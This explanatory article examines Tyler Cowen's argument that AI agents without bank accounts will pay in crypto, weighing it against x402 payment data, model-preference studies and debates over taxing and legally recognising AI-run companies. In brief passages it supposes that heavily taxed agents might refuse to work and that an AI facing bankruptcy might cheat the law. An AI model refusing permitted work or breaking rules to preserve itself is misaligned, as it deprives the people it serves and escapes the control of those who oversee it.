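# Tyler Cowen on AI agents as economic actors and their use of crypto

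## The argument that AI agents without bank accounts will use crypto

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University who has written the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok since 2003. He also wrote columns for Bloomberg for years, and by 2026 was writing them for The Free Press. Since 2023 he has argued that AI systems will earn, hold and spend money, and that those without bank accounts will pay in cryptocurrency. He has since written about tax, courts and liability for AI agents, and in August 2026 he wrote an essay with Sonia Farrell Pearson on requiring agents that nobody owns to hold capital.

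An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as finding and buying a service, without a person approving each one. Cowen's earlier texts mostly use the word "bot". Crypto, short for cryptocurrency, means digital assets on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone with the right key, a long secret number, can hold and send these assets without a bank. Bitcoin and Ether are the best known, and their dollar prices swing widely. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and backed by reserves that its issuer holds. In economics, a medium of exchange is whatever buyers pay with and sellers accept, even if people save in something else. Unlike blockchains, banks must follow know-your-customer rules, which legally require them to establish who their customers are.

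### A bot that teaches mathematics

In *What's the Best Use for Crypto?*, a Bloomberg column of June 9 (reprinted in full by Advisor Perspectives), Cowen (2023) starts with the example of a charity that wants to give poor schoolchildren a bot to teach them mathematics. The bot will have expenses. It may have to pay license and registration fees in some jurisdictions, buy add-ons as teaching methods improve, and buy better translation if it works abroad.

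The claim that agents need money at all is mostly about technology. Cowen cites what he calls well-known arguments that "agentic" bots are often more efficient than "tool" bots, which act only when someone uses them. He infers that agents need a kind of money that fits with some autonomy. The inference fails if an agent can work autonomously without money of its own. For example, the charity could sign a yearly contract with a translation supplier, and the bot would use the service the charity had already bought.

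Cowen writes that payments would be easy if AIs could have bank accounts, but he thinks that unlikely any time soon. Few banks are ready for it, and he imagines the public outcry if a bank failed and the government had to bail out the accounts of bots. So the bots stay "unbanked". This claim is mainly legal and partly political, and the US rule on customer identification only partly supports it. The text published by the FFIEC, the joint examination council of the US bank regulators, defines a customer as "a person that opens a new account", and software is not a person in law. But the same definition, which BankersOnline also reproduces, covers an individual who opens an account for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". On a generous reading, the charity's director could open an account for the bot much as a treasurer does for a club, and the bank would check the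 director's identity. A regulator might not accept that comparison. A bank might also decline because it has duties beyond identifying the customer. Guidance on the website of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, also mentions suspicious activity reports, and a bank may have little idea what normal activity looks like for a bot. Still, the rule is a much bigger obstacle for an agent without a sponsor than for one with a willing sponsor.

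Cowen acknowledges that owners could get around the banks' refusal. Some might give a bot access to their own checking accounts, and others might want to approve every purchase. He suspects that most people would rather let a bot act alone than take on "all those risks and hassles", but he offers no evidence for this. He also leaves out the option of giving a bot a limited sum. An owner who puts $50 into a crypto wallet can lose no more than $50, but a prepaid card sets the same limit, so crypto is the better choice here only if it is easier to set up. Some owners also already let agents use their accounts. In *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an American Banker opinion piece of December 2025, Gorelov describes agents that check balances, transfer funds and make investment decisions for bank customers, and calls for "know your agent" rules to govern them.

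Cowen adds that many bots may have no owner, possibly because people fear indictment in a foreign country over what their bot said or did. His case for crypto is strongest here, because an ownerless bot has no owner's account to share and no one to approve its purchases. The case assumes that giving up ownership also removes liability. If courts pursue whoever built or released the bot, people lose most of their reason to give up ownership (a later section covers the law). The case also depends on technology, because an ownerless bot must earn enough to pay for its own computing or it stops running.

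That leaves crypto. The safest claim in the argument is that an agent can technically use it, since a key works for whoever or whatever holds it. But the payee must also be willing to accept crypto. A licensing office, the first creditor in Cowen's example, will probably want local currency, and the exchanges that convert crypto into dollars have their own know-your-customer duties. Crypto is therefore most useful to an agent when the seller is another agent or a business willing to keep the crypto it receives.

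Critics often object that dollars are a more efficient means of exchange than crypto. Cowen does not dispute this, but he argues that "if AI bots can't use dollars, then they will have to use crypto." That is a fair answer as long as banks won't serve agents and the agents' owners dislike the workarounds. If an agent can have a dollar account with a spending limit, the efficiency objection applies in full. Stablecoins, which Cowen's column doesn't mention, also make the contrast between dollars and crypto less sharp, since an agent without a bank account can use them to pay in something worth a dollar.

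### A small economy that holds up prices

Cowen expects agents to start with existing assets, "such as Bitcoin and Ether". Later they may invent their own coins for convenience, and because they should be good with numbers, they might hold several kinds at once to spread risk. They might also trade electricity futures, since their growth will depend on the price of power. He thinks the bots' crypto economy could become considerably more complex than the human one, though perhaps only a small percentage of GDP. Even so, he argues, it would help sustain crypto prices. Humans who deal with the bots, for instance to donate to the mathematics teacher, would also need some crypto.

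The claim about prices also requires agents to hold their coins for a while. The average balance they need equals their yearly spending divided by the number of times a year each coin changes hands. Suppose, for illustration, that agents spend $100 billion a year in Bitcoin, about a third of one percent of US GDP. If each coin changes hands once a month, agents hold about $8.3 billion of Bitcoin. If it changes hands once an hour, they hold about $11 million, too little to noticeably affect the price. Agents would therefore support Bitcoin's price much more by saving in it than by only making payments with it.

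Two parts of Cowen's forecast are also in tension. He expects agents to support the prices of existing coins, but if agents issue their own, the new coins compete with the existing ones. Cowen had made this argument about competition himself ten years earlier.

### From a predicted crash to a use for crypto

In a 2013 blog post, *How and why Bitcoin will plummet in price*, Cowen considers what happens when anyone can launch a rival coin. In his example, Bitcoin costs $500, and a company offers "QuitCoin" for $400, designs it so that buyers expect it to gain value, and spends $50 a unit on marketing. The company and the buyers both benefit, and Bitcoin has to fall to about $450. Other coins then arrive at $300 and $200, and the process continues until the dominant coin is worth about $50, the cost of marketing a competitor. Rivals enter to earn seigniorage, the gain from issuing money that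 costs less to make than it will buy. Cowen supposes that a coin's creators take this gain at the start and share some of it with early adopters to get a market going.

The economist Eli Dourado accepted most of this reasoning but rejected the conclusion. A currency becomes more useful as more people accept it. In *Tyler vs. Tyler on cryptocurrency network externalities*, Dourado argued that Bitcoin's price should reflect how large that advantage will be in the future, which could well justify the $20 billion that Cowen gave as the value of all Bitcoin. Dourado expected room for two or three major cryptocurrencies, much as there are three major credit card companies, and noted that Bitcoin can adopt improvements that rivals try out first. He also pointed out that in 2011 Cowen had thought these network effects were too strong for Bitcoin to succeed. Events have favored Dourado on the price,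 as Bitcoin stood near $44,000 ten years later.

Cowen changed his mind about crypto. In September 2021 he said on Ezra Klein's podcast that he was being "slowly converted" to it and no longer thought it a bubble, as UnHerd (2021) reported. By January 2023, according to Bankless' *Why Crypto is Underrated with Tyler Cowen* (2023), he was calling himself "crypto-hopeful". He opens the June column by conceding that crypto's advocates had never quite found a convincing use for it, then argues that AI agents provide one.

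Cowen was more guarded about AI agents six months later. In Marginal Revolution's *The resurgence of crypto* (2023), posted in December, he compares crypto to a lottery ticket with a good chance of paying off. It pays off if someone can build a lasting crypto infrastructure and connect it to mainstream finance. That might include wallets that work with credit cards, crypto holdings at Fidelity or Vanguard, and stablecoins as "programmable money". Last, "on a more exotic plane", he lists AI agents, which "might" use crypto to trade with each other if they are "denied standard checking accounts". This is weaker than his June claim that agents would "have to" use crypto, and he says he is only describing outcomes to which the market assigns some chance. He also now describes crypto that the banks have joined, whereas in June he described an economy running parallel to them.

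The word "exotic" drew an email from Robert Sams, a reader who had been thinking about the same thesis for years. Sams, in *Robert Sams on the future of crypto*, which Cowen published on the blog, argued that the language models and blockchains of the day were arguably already good enough. An agent needs no general intelligence for this, he wrote, only the ability to produce something people will pay for. The obstacles that remained seemed to him more tractable, such as how an agent could learn to trust the data and computing power it buys. (His idea of "economic personhood" belongs with the legal questions.)

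### Bitcoin, stablecoins or a new coin

Cowen asked Chris Dixon, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whether AIs trading with each other would prefer Bitcoin or stablecoins. He asked this in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025), recorded on March 26, 2025.

Dixon did not choose between stablecoins and Bitcoin, and his firm had invested in both. It had just backed a company building stablecoin infrastructure for AI agents, and it had also funded Lightspark, a payment system on top of Bitcoin from David Marcus, who once ran Facebook's Libra currency project. Dixon thought Bitcoin's changing value, the usual complaint about paying with it, might not matter between machines, which could complete a payment in milliseconds or less, before the price had time to change. He also repeated Marcus's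 argument that Bitcoin is the only crypto asset that no country regards as belonging to another.

The answer on volatility is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Cowen's forecast about prices. An agent that holds Bitcoin for a few milliseconds faces almost no price risk, but it also adds almost nothing to the demand for holding Bitcoin.

Dixon asked how to handle know-your-customer rules, anti-money-laundering rules and liability when an AI spends money, but he offered few answers. He called this "a really interesting area of innovation". The founder his firm had backed was a veteran of regulated finance. That matters for Cowen's argument because in 2023 the attraction of crypto was that it let agents avoid the banks' entry requirements. If the companies that serve agents build identity checks into stablecoin payments, an agent with no accountable person behind it may be shut out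 there too.

Cowen then suggested that AIs might choose neither and create their own tokens, reasoning that "the seigniorage from Bitcoin has gone to early humans" and that AIs could design something better. An agent that adopts Bitcoin has to get it from people who mostly acquired it more cheaply. If agents issue a token and others accept it, the agents keep that gain. This is the same idea as QuitCoin, with AIs in place of the company. Dixon thought it quite possible that AIs would do this, though he said it depends on what people allow them to do and which systems people connect them to. Dourado's objection to QuitCoin also applies here, since a new token is of little use until others accept it. This may be less of a problem for agents than for people, because software can quote prices in many currencies and convert between them cheaply, but agents would still need someone to accept the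 token as payment for electricity.

A year later, in March 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a research group that promotes Bitcoin, published some evidence on which money language models choose in hypothetical situations. Its study, *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, told 36 models to act as autonomous economic agents and gave each model 28 open-ended scenarios nine times, producing 9,072 answers.

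| Purpose | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving over several years | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Everyday payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |

Taken at face value, the split fits Cowen's argument fairly well, since the models would pay in stablecoins and save in Bitcoin, and saving supports a currency's price. In 86 answers, models proposed units of energy or computing power, which hints at AI-made money, but they proposed them only for stating prices, never for paying or saving. However, the models were answering hypothetical questions and had nothing at stake. The results also varied by developer. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68% of the time on average and OpenAI's 26%, which suggests that training shapes the answers at least as much as any economic reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose bank money almost as often as stablecoins, 37.7% against 38.9%. An agent's owner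 may well decide what it pays with, whatever the model would pick.

Cowen pressed Dixon at some length on the risk of stablecoin runs, in which holders doubt the reserves and all demand their dollars at once. Dixon answered that a bill then before Congress would require full reserves. Cowen asked why people would not move to foreign issuers, in Estonia or Argentina for example, that pay a higher return because they are not fully backed. Each holder would enjoy the return and ignore the risk to everyone else. Dixon hoped that other countries would copy the American rules. Cowen doubted it, given how much international cooperation had broken down by 2025. Dixon then hoped that large, legitimate firms such as Stripe and Visa would keep the risky issuers at the margins.

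Neither of them applied this to agents, but it seems to apply to them fairly strongly. An agent that cannot pass an identity check at a regulated American exchange is likely to use a lightly regulated foreign coin, which is also the kind most exposed to a run.

Later in the conversation Cowen asked whether Dixon would consider a funding proposal from an AI. Dixon said that for now AIs "can't open a bank account. They can't send money." Cowen replied that they would do it with crypto, "and maybe this is two years from now", which would be about March 2027. By 2026 investors were already taking the broader idea seriously. Bloomberg's *AI’s Money Bots Are Here and Everyone Wants to Handle Their Cash* (2026) reported that one research firm's scenario, in which agents bypass card fees, wiped billions of dollars off the value of Visa, Mastercard and American Express in one day.

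## What AI agents have paid with so far

In May 2025, about two months after Cowen's conversation with Dixon, the American crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402, an open protocol that lets software, including AI agents, pay for web requests, usually in stablecoins. Agents can also pay in other ways, such as with their owners' cards, but every x402 payment leaves a public record on a blockchain, so these payments give outsiders the best way to check Cowen's forecast.

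### How an x402 payment works

The protocol is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for a kind of online payment that never caught on (Visa, *Agentic payments from the ground up*). *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026), written for TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto transactions, describes the steps. Suppose an agent needs a business record that costs three cents. It requests the record, and the seller's server replies with code 402 and the price. The agent uses its key to sign an authorization to transfer three cents, then resends the request with the authorization attached. A service called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the processing fee, known as gas. The server then releases the record.

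A three-cent card payment makes no sense because card fees include a fixed charge. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe charges 2.9% plus 30 cents for a standard online card payment in the US. That fee would be ten times the price of a three-cent purchase and would exceed the price of anything under about 31 cents. Gas for an x402 payment costs roughly a quarter of a cent.

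The fixed fee rules out three-cent card payments, but an owner could buy $20 of credit from a supplier by card, at a cost of 88 cents in fees, and let the agent spend it three cents at a time. Prepaying works well for a supplier the agent uses constantly but badly for one it uses once, so the advantage of x402 is largest for an agent that buys from many sellers it has never dealt with.

### Counting the payments

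The most widely reported count comes from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in October that x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, had grown from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. Chainalysis also found that the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, so developers appear to be giving agents budgets for continuing work.

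However, x402 does not require the payer to be an AI agent. A simple script can follow the same steps and leave the same record. TRM Labs counted $52.7 million over 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.62 million, remained.

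Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The permissive test accepts any payer whose payments average under a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. The tests are debatable, and Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys the same three-cent record every hour fails both. The registry is also a weak guide to which agents exist. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with a live service behind it.

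In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the money reached anyone independent of the payer, which is easier to observe. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million on Base over the 280 days up to June 23, 2026. The blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender of each transaction, so they identified the true payer from the signature on the authorization, then traced where the payers' wallets got their money. They grouped wallets that had been funded by the same unusual source or whose addresses shared an improbable pattern, and sorted the payments into three classes.

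| Class of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and payee are in the same cluster, but the cluster is not fully closed | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: no link found between payer and payee | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal cluster, 337 wallets belonging to an operator called lnpay made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own collecting address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them.

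Those 31.6 million payments cost lnpay only $6,917, because the facilitators paid the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in gas, which facilitators would again pay. Some people have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings sort services by number of payments and promoters of several crypto tokens point to x402's volume. When the dominant facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, the daily count fell by about 684,000, though some large operators were winding down around the same time. The number of payers hasn't grown steadily either. It fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 118,764 in November, when monthly payments peaked at 64 million.

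The method can't establish how much of the rest is genuine commerce. A platform that holds its customers' money may move it between its own wallets because customers bought something, so some internal payments could reflect real demand. If all of them do, and all the unattributed payments are genuine too, the total is $20.26 million. Only about a hundredth of that, $187,861, demonstrably went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalog from payers with no known link to them. Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers may have missed some links.

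They measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where 0 means the same rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for customers of catalog services, compared with 0.08 for payers in fictitious payments and 0.12 for the operator clusters. The buyers most likely to be real are active during something like human hours, which suggests software working for people while they are awake, more than agents running their own businesses.

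Jin and colleagues drew a more favorable conclusion from similar data. In the 30 days before August 3, 2026, they counted 11.64 million payments on Base worth $639,049, a mean of 5.5 cents, and described an active market in small services. They checked that each transfer was an x402 payment and removed duplicates, but they did not check whether payer and payee were connected. They counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, which would be odd in a market for data and computing, where a supplier usually has many customers. Ling and colleagues found that the 25,163 offers in Coinbase's catalog led to only 811 distinct recipients. Most of the 84,314 sellers in Jin's count are probably just addresses that received some money.

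The published totals are also inconsistent. Ling's count to late June and Jin's count for July add up to 148 million payments, but *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives Chainalysis's total as of the end of September as 138.5 million. The counters evidently apply different rules. The differences can be very large in dollar terms. The data vendor Bitquery put x402 payments in August at $2.59 billion across five blockchains, but 88% of that went through one contract for moving funds between blockchains.

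### Dollars instead of Bitcoin

There is much less doubt about which asset the payers use. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money in TRM's count was USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a similar figure, 98.6%, from a Keyrock report. The two academic studies provide no evidence on this point because both counted only USDC payments on Base.

Cowen had expected agents to begin with Bitcoin and Ether and perhaps move on to coins of their own. TRM counted only about $210,000 in all assets other than USDC, including any coins that agents may have issued. New tokens played a part in the first surge of payments, in October 2025, when people used x402 to mint a token called PING, but they paid for it in USDC. Base uses Ether for gas, so x402 creates some demand for Ether. Ling estimates that this came to about $356,000 over nine months, which facilitators paid.

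This undermines the claim that agents will support crypto prices. Suppose that all of Ling's $20.26 million was genuine spending by agents, which is generous, and that it continued at the same rate. If agents kept a month's spending in their wallets, they would hold about $2.2 million in total. Because they would hold it in USDC, they would increase demand for the dollar assets in Circle's reserves, but not directly for Bitcoin.

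Cowen was right that agents would use crypto, but so far they seem to use it for a different reason. He argued that they would turn to it because they can't get bank accounts. In the typical case that Grigera Naón describes, a developer puts USDC into the agent's wallet as an allowance. The agent's owner presumably has a bank account, and the agent pays in stablecoins because its purchases are too small for cards. The payments are also weak evidence of what agents prefer, since USDC is the default in x402's standard setup.

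The Bitcoin Policy Institute's experiment had no such default, since its scenarios named no currency. Across all of them, models chose Bitcoin in 48.3% of answers, stablecoins in 33.2% and bank money in 8.9%. Bitcoin's overall lead came from the scenarios about saving, which made up a quarter of the total. In the rest, which covered paying, settling accounts and stating prices, stablecoins led Bitcoin by 42% to 38%.

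The institute also argues that more capable models prefer Bitcoin more strongly. Its evidence is that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose Bitcoin 41.3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose it 91.3% of the time. But the newer Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 76.6% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 only 18.3%. The institute concludes that demand for Bitcoin infrastructure will grow. It calls the models' answers "revealed preferences", but economists use that term for preferences they infer from actual choices, usually purchases, and these models bought nothing. Nobody has yet published a comparable test in which agents choose the currency and spend real money.

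### Whether agents need money at all

Cowen and the institute both assume that agents will use some kind of money. They might not need it if capable software can find and arrange complicated swaps. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas tested this with a simulation. Several language-model agents each start with one good and want a different one. Each agent acts once per round and succeeds if it ends up with the good it wants.

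Barter requires finding someone who has what you want and also wants what you have. With N agents and random wants, the chance that the owner of the good you want also wants yours is one in N − 1. A swap is certain to work with two agents, but with twelve the chance is one in eleven, and agents without a direct match must find longer chains of trades. In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, fewer than half of the trades succeeded once there were 8 to 12 agents, and a central planner improved this only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs led to a few more successful trades, but the IOUs never came to circulate as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible. When Krishnan and Imas added an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

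The exchange introduced both money and a central place to trade, so either or both may have helped. Comparing it with the planner partly separates the two, since the planner was also a central hub but had no money. The simulation is tiny and its exchange worked without friction, but it supports Cowen's assumption that agents need a medium of exchange. It also counts slightly against his suggestion that they will create their own, because these agents had good reason to turn IOUs into money and did not. Deliberately issuing a token on a blockchain would be easier, but an agent would still have to persuade others to accept it.

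### Agents with cards and bank accounts

Cowen's argument depends most on the premise that agents stay unbanked. By 2026 payment companies had built several ways for an agent to spend its owner's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a merchant verify that a user authorized the agent's purchase. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe lets people buy things while chatting with an AI assistant. In June 2026 Visa was preparing to handle card payments by agents on ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics*. According to OpenZeppelin, AgentCard, which the blockchain company Alchemy launched the same month, pays by card by default and switches to stablecoins where the merchant supports them.

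These are versions of the workaround that Cowen considered in 2023, when he suspected that most owners would not want the risks and hassles of sharing an account. The payment companies are trying to remove the hassles. It is unclear how many people use these payment methods, because card networks don't publish their transactions as blockchains do. In January 2026 the consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners had no data on agent payments and believed they were still negligible (*Flagship Market Tracker*, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *There's a strong case for AI and crypto*, cites Bloomberg's judgment that agents' stablecoin payments were a tiny part of a global e-commerce market of nearly $7 trillion a year.

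Card payments by agents could overtake x402 in value with few users. If agents booked 1,300 flights a month at $500 each, they would spend more by card than the $639,049 that Jin and colleagues counted in 30 days of x402 payments. Visa expects agents to use cards for purchases on a person's behalf, such as flights and subscriptions, and stablecoins for tiny payments between programs. Visa has an obvious interest in predicting card use, but a comparison of fees supports both predictions. The division may also become less clear, because the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the payments company Tempo can settle in either stablecoins or ordinary currency, though it handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

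*An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a Rentier Digital blog post that lists a CoinDesk story among its sources, describes an agent named Manfred that Justice Conder, a developer in Ohio, set up. On May 1, 2026, Manfred reportedly used a service called ClawBank to form a limited liability company, get a US tax number and open a federally insured bank account. Less than two months earlier, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had said agents could not open bank accounts because they fail identity checks. The same post says another company, Meow, began offering agents accounts, cards and transfers in April.

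If the account is accurate, software can now do most of the paperwork. But Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor, so the agent had a sponsor. Manfred's case therefore weakens Cowen's premise only for agents with a willing sponsor, not for agents that nobody owns.

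## Who taxes, judges and answers for an agent

Manfred's company has a human guarantor, so a tax office or an unhappy customer knows whom to pursue. Many of the agents Cowen has in mind have no guarantor. He discussed them in a column on tax in April 2023, two months before his column on crypto.

### Taxing an agent without an owner

Cowen (2023), in *We’re putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, writes that AI agents can already create other agents, and that some of these will have no human or corporate owner to whom a tax office could assign their income. The government could let them work tax-free, "like honeybees do", but that would give owners a reason to give up their agents. An owner could program an agent to serve them, renounce it or sell it to a shell corporation, and keep using it untaxed.

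Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent earns $100,000 a year keeping books for small firms and spends $20,000 on computing. If its owner pays 25% tax on the $80,000 profit, the owner keeps $60,000. If the owner renounces the agent and it pays no tax, it can spend the full $80,000 on services for its former owner, who gains the $20,000 that would have gone to tax. The agent could also cut its price to $80,000 and still provide $60,000 of services, as much as the owner kept before. A human bookkeeper who matched that price would take home $60,000 after tax instead of $75,000, even if the agent were no better at the job. Cowen therefore expects untaxed agents to have a pronounced advantage over taxed workers and people to release too many of them.

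An owner gains from renouncing an agent only if it keeps serving them afterward. In the example, those services must be worth more than 75% of the agent's profit. In general, the share must exceed one minus the tax rate. This is why Cowen thinks that success at alignment, meaning getting AI agents to do what people want, would make the avoidance problem worse. It is also a reason for low tax rates, though he doesn't mention it. At a 10% tax, the owner would gain only if the agent's services were worth more than 90% of its profit.

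Cowen's alternative is to tax the agents' labor and have them file their own returns. He suggests they should arguably pay a higher rate than people, since income tax discourages people from working partly because they can enjoy leisure instead, and AIs don't enjoy leisure in the same way. But he wants the rate to stay moderate, because "incentives still matter". Agents that lose most of their income to tax can't invest in improving themselves, which would lower tax revenue in the long run. At high rates, agents might also work less or refuse to work at all, and a country such as Estonia or El Salvador might offer its own agents' labor tax-free. Some people might also want a wealth tax, to stop very patient and clever agents from gaining too much influence. Cowen answers that if agents invest that well, people will want the benefits.

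A tax on agents' earnings would still not cover the services they give away. Cowen considers a gift tax on whatever people receive from an AI, but he doubts that the IRS, the US tax agency, could find and value the gifts. He also worries about owners who deduct an agent as a business expense, disown it and let it run much of their business. That case seems less serious than he suggests, since free services lower a firm's costs and so raise its taxable profit. The treasury loses more when the agent plans its former owner's holidays or tutors their children. US courts can disregard a transfer of title that leaves the benefits with the former owner, though the IRS would first have to prove which agent serves whom. Cowen thinks these problems will probably be small in the short run.

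### Settling disputes without a court

In his June 2023 column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Cowen argues that a bot economy will need property rights and legal institutions for the same reasons a human one does. In his example, the mathematics bot buys a translation upgrade from another bot, and the upgrade is defective. The bots can't go to the Fairfax County Courthouse, so Cowen expects many to agree beforehand to arbitration, usually by another bot. The arbitrator would record its ruling on a blockchain, if necessary with a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds or moves assets when set conditions are met. Once the ruling is recorded, Cowen writes, the new property rights "will have been defined".

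Enforcing those rights is harder. Suppose the upgrade cost $200. If the bots left the money in a smart contract until the buyer had tested the upgrade, the arbitrator's ruling can release it without anyone else acting. If the buyer paid in advance, the arbitrator can record that the seller owes $200, but only the seller's key can send the money back. A seller that keeps its money on another blockchain, or in its owner's bank account, can ignore the ruling. Its reputation would suffer, but a program can start again under a new key. An ordinary court could order an identifiable owner to pay, but the system was supposed to work without those courts.

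Even a deposit may cover only part of a loss. If the faulty translation ruined a term of lessons and the charity spent $5,000 repeating them, the $200 deposit would cover 4% of that. The arbitrator also has to find out whether the translation was bad, and a blockchain contains no evidence of that unless someone puts it there.

Cowen expects some bots to limit their liability by contract. Anyone dealing with such a bot would agree not to sue it for more than a set amount, and people who hire a bot for dangerous work might agree on a tougher standard. He thinks these "corporate laws" would develop faster than human ones and that people might learn from them. But a real company's limited liability also binds people who never dealt with it, which a contract can't do. Suppose the translation service copied its text from a publisher's book. The publisher never agreed to arbitration or to a cap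 on damages, so if it can find someone to sue, it can claim its full loss in an ordinary court.

Courts may look for that someone among the people behind the software. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case about a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, which runs largely on smart contracts. A federal court in California found that the DAO could count as a general partnership, whose members have no limited liability. Cowen had yet to see a human-run DAO succeed at significant scale, but he thought bots might learn to make DAOs work. If all of a DAO's members were ownerless bots, the publisher would have no partner to sue.

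In his email, which Cowen published without comment, Sams suggested that agents could do without legal status. He argued that an AI can't really act on its own behalf unless it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. He found it hard to imagine governments granting AI these powers of a legal person, because every legal entity has a human with legal duties behind it. He thought blockchains offer "economic personhood" instead, which an AI has if it can buy its own computing power and cover its costs by selling services that people or other AIs value.

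Blockchains provide only some of the four powers. A key gives an agent control of assets, which is close to owning them, and a smart contract can carry out a bargain. But an agent can recover only money that a smart contract already holds, and nobody can make it answer a claim that it didn't agree to in advance. The publisher is no better off, and the agent can't ask a court to return what a thief takes. Sams expected such AIs to be very vulnerable to attack outside the protected systems of the big technology companies. He thought people could make a business of checking facts that agents can't easily check, such as whether it is 41°C in lower Manhattan. A similar service could tell Cowen's arbitrator whether the translation was any good.

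### The dispute over companies run by AI

Sams thought AI was unlikely to gain legal personhood, and at least two US states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws that deny it. But a company is already a legal person, so an AI could gain most of the same powers by running one. Corporate law is often an obstacle. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

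Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to remove that obstacle. He proposed a "non-human corporation" in the Financial Times on June 4, 2026. AI agents or robots would operate it, with human shareholders allowed but not required. According to PYMNTS, he argued that AI systems that exercise their own judgment in unpredictable conditions can't exist without limited liability. He compared the idea to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

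The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later. He warned that legal status would give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country which granted it could end up governed by non-human corporations. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports two further objections. The first is that removing the accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. The second is that the Dutch East India Company is a poor precedent, since it burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

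Milei answered on June 18 in a statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He mainly argues that legal personhood gives an organization assets of its own, which the people it harms can claim. He reasons that if AI companies are riskier than human ones, the case for personhood gets stronger, because victims need those assets more. He adds that humans also exploit loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He also says an AI company would have none of what the state gave the Dutch East India Company: territory to administer, military force and the right to make treaties.

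He also accuses Harari of contradicting himself. Harari says that AI will be reckless because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei concludes that AI firms will probably be more cautious than humans. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent desperate to avoid bankruptcy has a reason to obey the law when it expects to get caught, but a reason to cheat when it is about to fail anyway. The argument about assets is better, but it depends on the company owning enough to pay its victims, which a law allowing it to own things doesn't ensure. Cowen and Pearson take up this problem in their essay.

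Accounts of the bill conflict. The government sent it to Congress on May 29. The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, describes two separate provisions. One lets companies do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without employees, if they put "Automated" in their names. The other creates a type of company modeled on the DAO. The Next Web, citing legal analyses, reports that this second type needs a human representative, a human promoter who has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and, wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer.

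The bill as filed therefore did include a type of company that AI could run, but under a different name from the one Milei used. The DAO, supposedly the most autonomous form, required several people. Some of the confusion probably comes from reports that treat the two forms as one. It is less clear whether an automated company needs human owners. The Next Web says that AI agents could own one, while Marval mentions only that it needs no employees.

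The government has since retreated. On August 19, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She spoke of "human" control but also said the managing body should include at least one *persona jurídica*, a legal person, which could be another company. An automated company might therefore satisfy the rule without a human, unless the final text requires one. The wording was still under discussion, and the full Senate was not due to debate the bill before the second week of September. There seem to be no reports of a vote since then, so the bill had probably not become law by December 2026.

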